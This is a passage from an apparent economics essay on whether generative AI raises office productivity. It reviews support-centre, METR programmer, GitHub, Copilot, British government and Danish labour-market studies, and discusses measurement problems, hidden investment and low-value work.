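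- **Firms are not investing.** The J-curve requires people to spend working time on training and new procedures, and time records would show whether they do. If each dollar of the $357 per employee that the median smaller firm planned to spend on AI went with three dollars of unrecorded work, the hidden investment would be about $1,070 per employee, or roughly 1 percent of output at the example firm. That is enough to hide a small gain, but it would take about 20 hours of each employee's time at $50 an hour. If staff spend an hour or two a year on training and nobody redesigns anything, there is little hidden investment to find.
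- **The deadline passes.** The Transformation Gap Index assumes that the value from AI emerges over 24 to 42 months. On that schedule, a firm that began reorganising in January 2023 should have had most of its gain by mid-2026. By contrast, an economist quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, says that new technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of three to five years "would be a huge change".

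Most firms had barely begun to reorganise by 2026, so the low gains their executives reported do not yet refute even the shorter forecast. They are evidence against the view that buying the tool would be enough. If the delay can last up to 30 years, no result before the 2050s could refute the delay explanation on timing alone, and the explanation would not help a firm decide whether to renew its AI subscriptions next year.

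## Customer support and software, where output can be counted

A few kinds of office work produce output that is already counted. Support centres log the customer problems they solve, and software teams record every change to a program. If AI did not change these counts, it would be hard to defend the measurement explanation, which says that accounts and statistics miss the gains. If AI does raise them, how quickly they rise bears on the claim that gains come only after firms reorganise.

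### Support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answer technical questions by text chat for a large American company that sells business software. The customers own small businesses in the United States, and most of the agents work in the Philippines. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time finding out what is wrong.

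The AI tool suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its developers built it on GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, and trained it further on customer chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. With the tool, they solved 15 percent more problems per hour.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session. Only two people ran the sessions, alongside their other duties, and the budget capped the number of agents. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. In an average team, 5 percent of the agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70 percent in January 2021.

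This staggered rollout lets researchers compare agents who have the tool with colleagues still waiting for it. Suppose an agent solves 2.0 problems an hour in October, gets the tool and solves 2.5 in November. A colleague without the tool goes from 1.8 to 2.0, perhaps because customers had easier questions that month. The tool's estimated effect is then 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3 problems an hour. Comparing each agent with their own past removes lasting differences in ability, and subtracting the colleague's change removes whatever affected everyone. The estimate would still be too high if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway, but that is less likely when the schedule depends on two trainers' free hours.

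In the raw data, agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it solved 1.7, a gap of almost 50 percent. But the agents who got the tool had already been solving 2.0 before it arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain at 24 percent after adjusting only for location and month, and at 15 percent after also adjusting for each agent's ability and experience. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results, but the researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else.

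Agents worked faster without giving worse answers, at least on average. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, though that increase may be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as others did after more than six. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little, probably because the tool passes on the best agents' own habits. When software failures stopped the suggestions, agents who had used the tool still did better than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it.

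*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a customer service field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The weakest fifth of agents followed 39 percent of the AI's suggestions, and the best fifth followed 18 percent. Customers' ratings rose for the weakest agents and slipped for the best. If the researchers ranked agents by their earlier ratings, some of this change would have happened without AI, because some people rank at the bottom only because they had a bad month.

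A support centre can easily turn saved time into output. Agents who finish a chat get the next customer, so they have little chance to sit idle, and the next customer's problem is about as important as the last one's. In the earlier formula, *r* (the share of freed time that people put to other work) and *v* (the value of that work) are therefore both close to 1. A clerk who finishes a report early may have no other task waiting.

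The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady. This suggests that gains from AI do not always have to wait for a long reorganisation, since the agents' only training was a three-hour session. But the developers had already made some of the complementary investment by adapting the tool to this kind of work. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models in later office software, so a weak model can be good enough if somebody adapts it to the job.

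Solving more problems per hour does not show that each problem was worth solving. A shop owner who spends 40 minutes in a chat wants an answer, but some questions may arise only because a screen in the software is confusing. The agent is then what Graeber called a duct taper, someone who deals with a fault that the company could have fixed. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 chats concern one confusing screen. If those chats are of average length, redesigning the screen would save a fifth of the agents' time, while solving 15 percent more problems per hour would save 13 percent.

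### METR's trials with programmers

The first careful experiment with experienced programmers, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, on software projects whose code is public. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. They listed their tasks first, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Listing the tasks in advance matters because AI can make people write longer code, or split one change into several, without getting more done.

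Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent time saving, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The slowdown finding is now dated. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same people. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found a slowdown much harder to believe by the time he wrote. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant. They had just done the work and were wrong about AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust the finance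 executives' direct estimates of its effect on output.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
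| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later ranges include zero, and the true savings were probably larger than the estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. The average saving is 22 percent, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving is 5 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

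METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the effect had changed. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. It estimates a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Giving everyone the same task prevents people from choosing work that suits their tool. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task and did not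 compare working with AI to working without it.

### Code written and software delivered

METR's trials measure how long a task takes. They don't show whether companies deliver more software, and the 2026 evidence on that is much less impressive than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, had much smaller effects than adopting an agent that writes and edits code alongside the developer:

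| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to add a change to a project) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | +10% | +20% |

The effect on releases was 29 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code and close to zero for the two other agents, though these estimates are imprecise.

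Demirer and colleagues think the effects shrink because people are the weak link. Somebody has to review the changes and decide what to publish, and extra code is of little use if the reviewers can't keep up. They fitted a model of this to the autocomplete figures. Suppose a tool multiplies the output of one stage by *g*, while people at the next stage work as before. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

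(0.75 × *g*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts a 54 percent rise in files, compared with the observed 51 percent. Even unlimited code would raise files by only 59 percent. Across all five steps from lines to releases, the same calculation shows that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Agents raised them by 20 percent, which suggests that agents also help with later stages. The model is very simplified, but it shows how a tool can be excellent at one step and add little to the final product. The implementation explanation covers this case because the procedures around the tool have not changed.

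More new apps are being published, but they don't appear to be getting more use in total. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues counted the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the total did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either.

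Of the software findings, this one comes closest to supporting the view that low measured output reflects the work rather than the tools, since developers produced far more apps that few people wanted. Demirer and colleagues note that the extra apps may be poor, or that users may need time to find them. Their data also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which matters more to offices than phone apps do.

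In Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks*, company software teams that used AI agents for six months cut their cycle time, a measure of how long development takes, by 16 percent. What Plandek calls "lead time to value" fell by only 4 percent, and teams delivered 27 percent fewer pieces of planned work per reported bug. Plandek sells tools for tracking software teams, so it benefits from showing that companies have hidden delays, but the pattern matches the one on GitHub.

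Some engineers are producing far more. The research group Epoch AI analysed contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool whose code is public, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one person's contributions would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate those times, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical.

### Whether better tools bring bigger gains

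If AI gains are low only because the work has little value, a better tool will free more hours but improve nothing that customers notice. If the tool is the problem, gains should grow as it improves, even though the work stays the same. Growing gains would therefore be evidence that the tool is the problem, if they are measured in finished work rather than hours saved.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on a fixed set of freelance projects that human professionals have already completed. According to its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which the best agent did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in under eight months. Clients had paid for this kind of work, so low value cannot explain the earlier failures. The best agent still fell short on about five in six projects.

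Demirer and colleagues found a similar link with model quality. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a much better model, Opus 4.5. The effect did not grow among people who adopted GitHub's autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change during the study. This suggests the better model caused most of the later growth and practice with the tool mattered less. But commits come early in production, and the gains shrink at later stages.

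Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found that higher-scoring models had almost no effect on finished code changes. On June 12, 2026, just after Fable 5 was released, a US export-control order cut off everyone's access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged (added to the project) within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher, a difference that could be chance. Separately, developers who upgraded to newer models merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not, with a likely range from 4.9 percent fewer to 10.2 percent more.

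The share of merged pull requests had little room to rise, since it was already 93 percent before Fable 5 came out. It is also a weak measure of quality, because in a sample, 95 percent of pull requests were merged by their own authors and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. The weekly count has no such ceiling, but it covers only a week on either side of each upgrade, and one pull request can contain much more work than another. Hua's result does not contradict METR's pilot, because developers who are short of ideas, reviewers or attention can finish each task sooner without finishing more tasks.

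The evidence suggests that weak tools held back gains in early 2025 and that better tools have made programmers much faster at given tasks, but not that the value of what they deliver has grown at the same rate.

### Faster work on less valuable tasks

Developers also change what they work on. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and researchers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked in three ways how much more value they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that people take on tasks that AI has made quick but that matter little. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would have taken too long to build by hand.

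These answers give a rough estimate of *v*. If people did everything three times as fast, and the extra work were as valuable as the old, they would produce three times the value, a gain of 2. They reported a gain of 0.4 to 1, so the extra work was worth a fifth to a half as much as the original work. The true figure could be higher, because the threefold speed probably applies only to the tasks they used AI for.

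The estimate also depends on people judging their own work, which METR's first trial showed to be unreliable. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. It could inspect public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The survey therefore supports the claim that extra work is worth less than average work more strongly than it supports any particular number.

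The consultant James Shore defines productivity in software as the value produced divided by the money spent. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), he separates this from delivery speed, which is how fast a team finishes assigned work "regardless of whether that work is actually useful or not". He adds that software teams have no standard unit of output, because features vary in size. Counting output makes it harder to blame a null result on measurement, but a count still does not measure how valuable the output is.

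### Why countable work may be a poor sample

Support chats and software are unusual in office work because their output can be counted. A support centre can count solved problems because a customer brought each one and can confirm that it is solved. Internal reports have no equivalent count, partly because it is often unclear who needs them. If pointless tasks are common in offices, they are probably more common in work that nobody counts, so a good result in a support centre is weak evidence about them.

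AI also does best where results are easy to check. AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the successful ones among many attempts and works best when a computer can tell success from failure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on both checkable and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker where the work required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Countable work may therefore combine more valuable tasks with more capable tools, and a study of it cannot separate the two advantages.

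Countable work can be useless too. A study like the one at the support centre would show a clear gain if a tool helped people fill in the unread forms at Graeber's care home, or make the two rival insurers' sales calls, 15 percent faster.

Large gains in countable work can have little effect on national output. If 4 percent of working hours went to jobs where AI raised output by 15 percent, and AI did nothing for the other 96 percent, total output would rise by 0.6 percent. Executives in the summer survey reported about the same gain for the past three years. The support agents' gains are therefore compatible with weak tools, badly fitted tools or pointless work in most other offices.

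## Copilot trials and Danish workplaces

Unlike support agents, most office workers don't have a queue of customers waiting, so a tool can save them time without raising their output. To learn whether the tool helps, researchers have to find out what workers do with the time they save.

### Email, documents and meetings

Microsoft can see part of what office workers do, because many of them read email, write documents and hold meetings in its software. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's records to study 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got Copilot for six months. Copilot could summarise email threads, draft replies, answer questions about a meeting from the transcript and write text in Word. The researchers, three of whom worked at Microsoft, could see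 when people opened an email or joined a meeting, but not what they wrote or said.

Nobody had to use the tool. One in ten of those who got it never did, and the median person used it in 39 percent of the weeks. Use differed widely between employers, averaging 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another. The firm someone worked for explained 26 percent of the variation in use, while their use of email, meetings and documents before the trial explained only 12 percent. Training or managers' attitudes may account for the differences between firms, but the researchers had no data on either.

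In these results, regular use means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks:

| | Average before the trial | Effect of getting Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours a week in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email conversations answered a week | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours a week in video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
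| Hours a week in Word | 1.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents completed a week | 0.8 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |

For the last column, Dillon and colleagues assume that the whole average saving came from people who became regular users because the draw gave them Copilot. The two email figures imply that these people were about 36 percent of the group, since 1.3 divided by 3.6 is 0.36. If occasional users saved time too, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

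The email figures may also overstate the work saved. The researchers counted an email session as ongoing until the person had gone 15 minutes without opening a message. Someone who spends the morning drafting a budget but opens an email every ten minutes is therefore recorded as emailing all morning. If that person starts reading email in two batches, the recorded time falls sharply, even if the reading takes as long as before. People with Copilot did group their email into fewer sessions. They still answered about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so the change probably didn't inconvenience their colleagues.

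Regular users gained about four hours a week free of email, but it is not clear how they used the time. They spent no more time in meetings, and neither their use of Word nor the number of documents they finished clearly increased. However, the data are consistent with anything from 2 percent fewer to 10 percent more finished documents among those who got Copilot. People may also have spent the hours on spreadsheets, phone calls or thinking, none of which the researchers measured.

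*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft's companion paper on the trial, reports that people with Copilot created modestly more Word documents and read colleagues' documents more often. This could mean that staff are better informed or that everyone has more to read.

### Why meetings did not get shorter

Copilot users turned to the tool most often in Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, yet their meetings took as much time as before. Dillon and colleagues consider two possible reasons. One is that summaries make meetings more useful, so people hold more of their discussions there and use up the time they might have saved. The other is that a worker can decide alone how to handle an inbox, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

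They find the second reason more convincing. If people had been moving new kinds of work into meetings, the mix of meetings should have changed, but time in recurring meetings stayed the same. The only habit that changed was a personal one, joining meetings late or leaving early. Before the trial, people did one or the other by more than five minutes in 31 percent of their meetings, and Copilot raised this share by half a percentage point.

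Two other results fit less well. Participants with more licensed colleagues than the median did not see their meetings shrink either, though this is weak evidence, since on average only 37 percent of their close colleagues had Copilot. The largest improvement in documents also came in shared work. Regular users finished documents with several authors in about nine days instead of twelve. Perhaps a main author can use Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits without asking them to work differently.

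Graeber's theory suggests another possibility, that many of these meetings had no purpose. If a weekly status meeting decides nothing and lasts an hour only because it is scheduled for an hour, no tool can help people finish it sooner. The implementation explanation also predicts that such a meeting will stay the same length, because nobody has redesigned the procedure around it. The measurement explanation is consistent with this too, if people follow a meeting better when they no longer have to take notes. The explanations differ on what would happen if someone cancelled the meeting, but nobody in the trial cancelled one.

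### Minutes saved in British government offices

The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for the last three months of 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year. Near the end of the trial, users picked a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

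Only 7,115 people answered the survey, just over a third of those with a licence, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who answered, 2 percent had not used it at all, whereas about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who didn't respond had saved no time, the average saving would be 9 minutes. Respondents also had to guess how long the same day would have taken without Copilot, and METR's programmers were badly wrong about a similar question.

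Two other departments used stricter methods. The Department for Work and Pensions compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 colleagues without licences, allowing for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The department gave out licences first-come, first-served, so the two groups may still have differed in ways the survey missed. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that participants saved about an hour a week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and bias in the survey responses.

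| Trial | Basis of the estimate | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Users' own estimates | about 2.2 hours |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Users' answers compared with non-users' | about 1.6 hours |
| HMRC | Licences allocated at random, survey answers adjusted for bias | about 1 hour |

Time savings were smaller in the studies with stricter methods. The studies also covered different staff, so method may not explain the whole gap, but an hour a week is a safer estimate than 26 minutes a day.

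### What a British department found when it looked further

For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 did so and let the department use their answers. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

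If officials threw the result away or would not have done the task without Copilot, the department counted all the time they spent as a loss. Suppose an official spends half an hour making a chart with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two and a half hours by hand. The simple calculation gives a two-hour saving. If the official would never have made the chart by hand, the adjusted calculation gives a half-hour loss.

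| Hours saved per task | Users' estimate | After adjusting for unused results | After also adjusting for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Creating pictures | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

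For data analysis, editing and meeting summaries, most of the reduction comes from the last step. Staff used Copilot for work that they would otherwise have left undone, as METR suspected of the technical workers it surveyed. The true saving lies between the figures in the last two columns. The last column treats all of this extra work as worthless, but an analysis that nobody had time for may reveal something important. The column before it values the work at the hours it would have taken by hand, although nobody thought it was worth those hours. The size of the true saving depends on how useful the new work was, which cannot be determined from the diaries.

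The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although the diaries had shown a saving. With so few people, differences in skill could explain some of these gaps. Still, the results suggest that Copilot was good at summarising and poor at spreadsheets, as one would expect from the implementation explanation.

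The department reported no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, but it had hardly tested for this. It collected little data on productivity because this was not a key aim, and it had no measurements from before the pilot. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement, but only six of them were interviewed. A department that advises on trade policy also has no count of cases settled, so better advice could easily go unrecorded. The measurement explanation is more plausible there than at a firm that sells its work.

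Some staff said they had spent the time they saved on policy and strategy, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions mentioned delivering projects, strategic planning and supporting senior leaders, which they considered more valuable than the routine tasks this work replaced. Graeber would have questioned whether the support for senior leaders was needed.

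### Pay and hours in Denmark

Time savings might eventually affect pay or working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023, and about as many in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including office clerks, accountants, teachers and software developers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

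Users said that AI chatbots saved them an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. This is close to HMRC's figure and well below the 15 percent gain at the American support centre. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users in the same occupations after the release of ChatGPT. They found no effect on either and ruled out an average effect of more than 1 percent.

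In a revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard extended the records to December 2024. They again found no effect and ruled out any above 2 percent. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT did, which is why it was important to compare each group with its own past. Pay did not change even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

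Neither result shows whether people produced more. The researchers had firms' financial records only up to 2022, so they could not measure output after ChatGPT was released. The Danish records show that employers did not pay for fewer hours, but not whether staff produced more in the hours they worked.

Unchanged pay is weak evidence that output hasn't changed, because employers may keep the gains. The first version of the paper estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay, which would turn a 2.8 percent gain into a pay rise of 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But that estimate assumes that workers reported their savings accurately. If they saved less than they thought, employers passed on a larger share of a smaller gain. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that some workers may accept the same pay because they value the chatbot for making their job easier.

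### What employers changed

Employers can do a lot to spread the tools. In the first version, 83 percent of workers had used chatbots for work where the employer encouraged it, and 47 percent where the employer did not. The revised version separates encouragement from the employer's other measures. Among workers whose employers did nothing, 41 percent had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 93 percent had used one, 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Users also reported larger benefits where employers encouraged use.

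Some of this could reflect which firms choose to encourage chatbots, since employers have more reason to do so where chatbots are useful. But firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained almost none of the difference in policy, and the results held when the researchers compared people with similar tasks. Much of the low use elsewhere therefore looks like something employers could change, consistent with the implementation explanation.

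Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their staffing, total hours or hiring compared with other workplaces, even when they added training and a company chatbot. This is hard to explain by low use alone, since one might expect some change at workplaces where nearly everyone had tried the tools. But these records would not show whether a firm sold more with the same staff, so the evidence counts mainly against the idea that wider use quickly reduces the need for workers.

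Humlum and Vestergaard also asked users what they did with the time they saved. About 85 percent moved some of it to other tasks, about 30 percent spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Users could choose more than one answer, so the percentages are shares of users, not of the time saved. The answers suggest that most users did not simply idle, although some may have underreported breaks to the national statistics office.

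The records do show, however, that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work. By December 2024, the earnings of those who had switched had grown 12 percentage points more since ChatGPT's release than those of other employed Danes. The comparison group includes people who stayed in their jobs, and many people switch because the new job pays more, so chatbots may explain little of the difference.

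### The work that chatbots created

Chatbots also gave people new things to do. About 8 percent of users whose employers took no initiative reported entirely new tasks, and about 17 percent did where employers were active. The new tasks that involved AI fell into three broad groups:

| Type of new task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | 42% | Marketing staff prompt a chatbot for product descriptions |
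| Checking AI's work, and ethics and compliance | 35% | Teachers look for homework that AI wrote |
| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | Legal staff write rules for its use |

Humlum and Vestergaard think firms may be in the trough of a J-curve, investing in new procedures before the returns arrive. The best evidence for this is the work of fitting AI into the workplace. A software developer who adapts a coding assistant to the firm's projects, for example, builds something colleagues can use for years. Rules for using AI may be as valuable, or they may only add paperwork.

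Most checking is ongoing, so employers should subtract the time it takes from the time saved. Homework is a worse case because students spend less time writing while teachers spend more time investigating, and nobody necessarily learns more. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, most of it monitoring or responding to students. A survey of time saved by users would include the students' savings but miss this extra work.

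### Workslop

Something similar may happen between colleagues. The Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated "Workslop" is Destroying Productivity* gave the name workslop to AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. It drew on a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees. The economist Jason Collins examines the survey's method in a blog post, *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (2025), and quotes the main question, which was how much of the work respondents had received from colleagues in the past month seemed to be AI-generated and was in fact unhelpful, low in quality or careless.

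Forty percent of respondents had received workslop, and respondents estimated that it made up 15 percent of the work they received. The researchers used the nearly two hours respondents spent dealing with it to calculate a cost of $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40 percent who received workslop.

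Collins objects that the survey does not show what these people would have received without AI. He has had plenty of poor work from humans, and someone who sends careless AI reports may have sent careless reports before. If the AI version is slightly better, the two hours are compatible with an improvement. The survey also asked only about bad AI work, not about a clear summary that saved someone an afternoon, so the answers cannot show whether AI saved or wasted time overall.

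Both points are right, and the lost time looks modest even if AI caused all of it. Two hours a month for 40 percent of staff is about 0.5 percent of all working time. The $186 works out at $93 an hour, which is high, so some people may have dealt with workslop more than once a month. Doubling the hours would raise the loss to about 1 percent. Danish users said they saved 2.8 percent, so workslop could cancel a noticeable part of that gain but probably not all of it.

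Knowing what recipients do with workslop would help separate the explanations. If a colleague has to rewrite an empty market analysis before the firm can set a price, the firm needed the analysis and AI did it badly, which fits the implementation explanation. If nobody rewrites it and nothing goes wrong, the firm did not need the analysis, whoever wrote it. The survey measured the time people spent on workslop, but did not count the documents they ignored without consequence.

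### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

Collins makes a similar complaint about a 2025 MIT report that led to headlines that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from 52 interviews at conferences, a review of more than 300 publicly known AI projects and a survey of 153 business leaders. Companies whose people attend conferences are not a random sample, and projects that companies announce may differ from those they keep quiet. Collins thinks readers can learn something from the report, but not that 95 percent of pilots are failing.

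Like the workslop survey, the headline lacks a comparison. Pilots of ordinary software often disappoint too, and a 95 percent failure rate would mean much less if the usual rate were 80 percent. The rate also depends on how failure is defined. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72 percent of diary keepers were satisfied with Copilot, but nobody demonstrated a gain in productivity. That pilot succeeded if the standard is satisfaction, but on productivity it either failed or was never properly tested.

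### Gains that stay with the individual

All the trials with known dates tested tools that are now old. Dillon's participants had the first release of Copilot, the British departments tested it in late 2024 and early 2025, and the second Danish survey took place in November and December 2024, when ChatGPT was the most common chatbot. The 2026 papers from Denmark and the Department for Work and Pensions are new analyses of the same period. Participants mostly asked an assistant for a draft or a summary, and few had anything like the agents that now write much of programmers' code. Current tools should save more time, so the estimate of an hour a week is out of date. What happens to the saved time depends more on the office than on the tools, and may have changed less.

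Executives still described the same gap in November 2026. In *AI's anti-change agents*, the Axios reporter Peck (2026) describes a private dinner she attended, where one personnel executive recalled inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. Others thought they might have to redesign whole workflows. Brian Elliott, of the workplace consulting firm Charter, told Peck that individuals report productivity gains but their companies, and even parts of those companies, see no results. He added that AI has made writing code faster without speeding up decisions about what to do with the code.

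Their account is ambiguous in the same way as the unchanged meetings. Employees may overestimate how much time they save, they may save real hours and spend them on things the firm does not need, or their colleagues may lose the time they gain. Redesigning workflows would help with some of these problems, but consultants have an interest in recommending it. Rob Hornby, a consultant at AlixPartners, told Peck that companies' confusion about AI was bringing his firm more business.

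Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Many things besides AI affect those figures, so they don't prove that the tools did nothing. But they make it less likely that large gains are reaching customers unnoticed, because customers would usually pay for at least some of them.

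Liability gives some firms a reason to hold back on AI, separate from poor tools or pointless work. Hornby said that companies that might be liable for an AI's mistakes are stopping the activity. A bank, for example, might have to refund a customer whose account an AI agent used to buy something the customer did not want. Staff at such a bank may keep drafting emails faster while the work that customers pay for stays the same.

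## Job applications written with AI

A support agent who solves more problems an hour helps more customers, but some tasks can go much faster with no overall benefit. Writing job applications is a well-studied example. AI writes a good cover letter in seconds, but employers still have the same number of jobs to fill.

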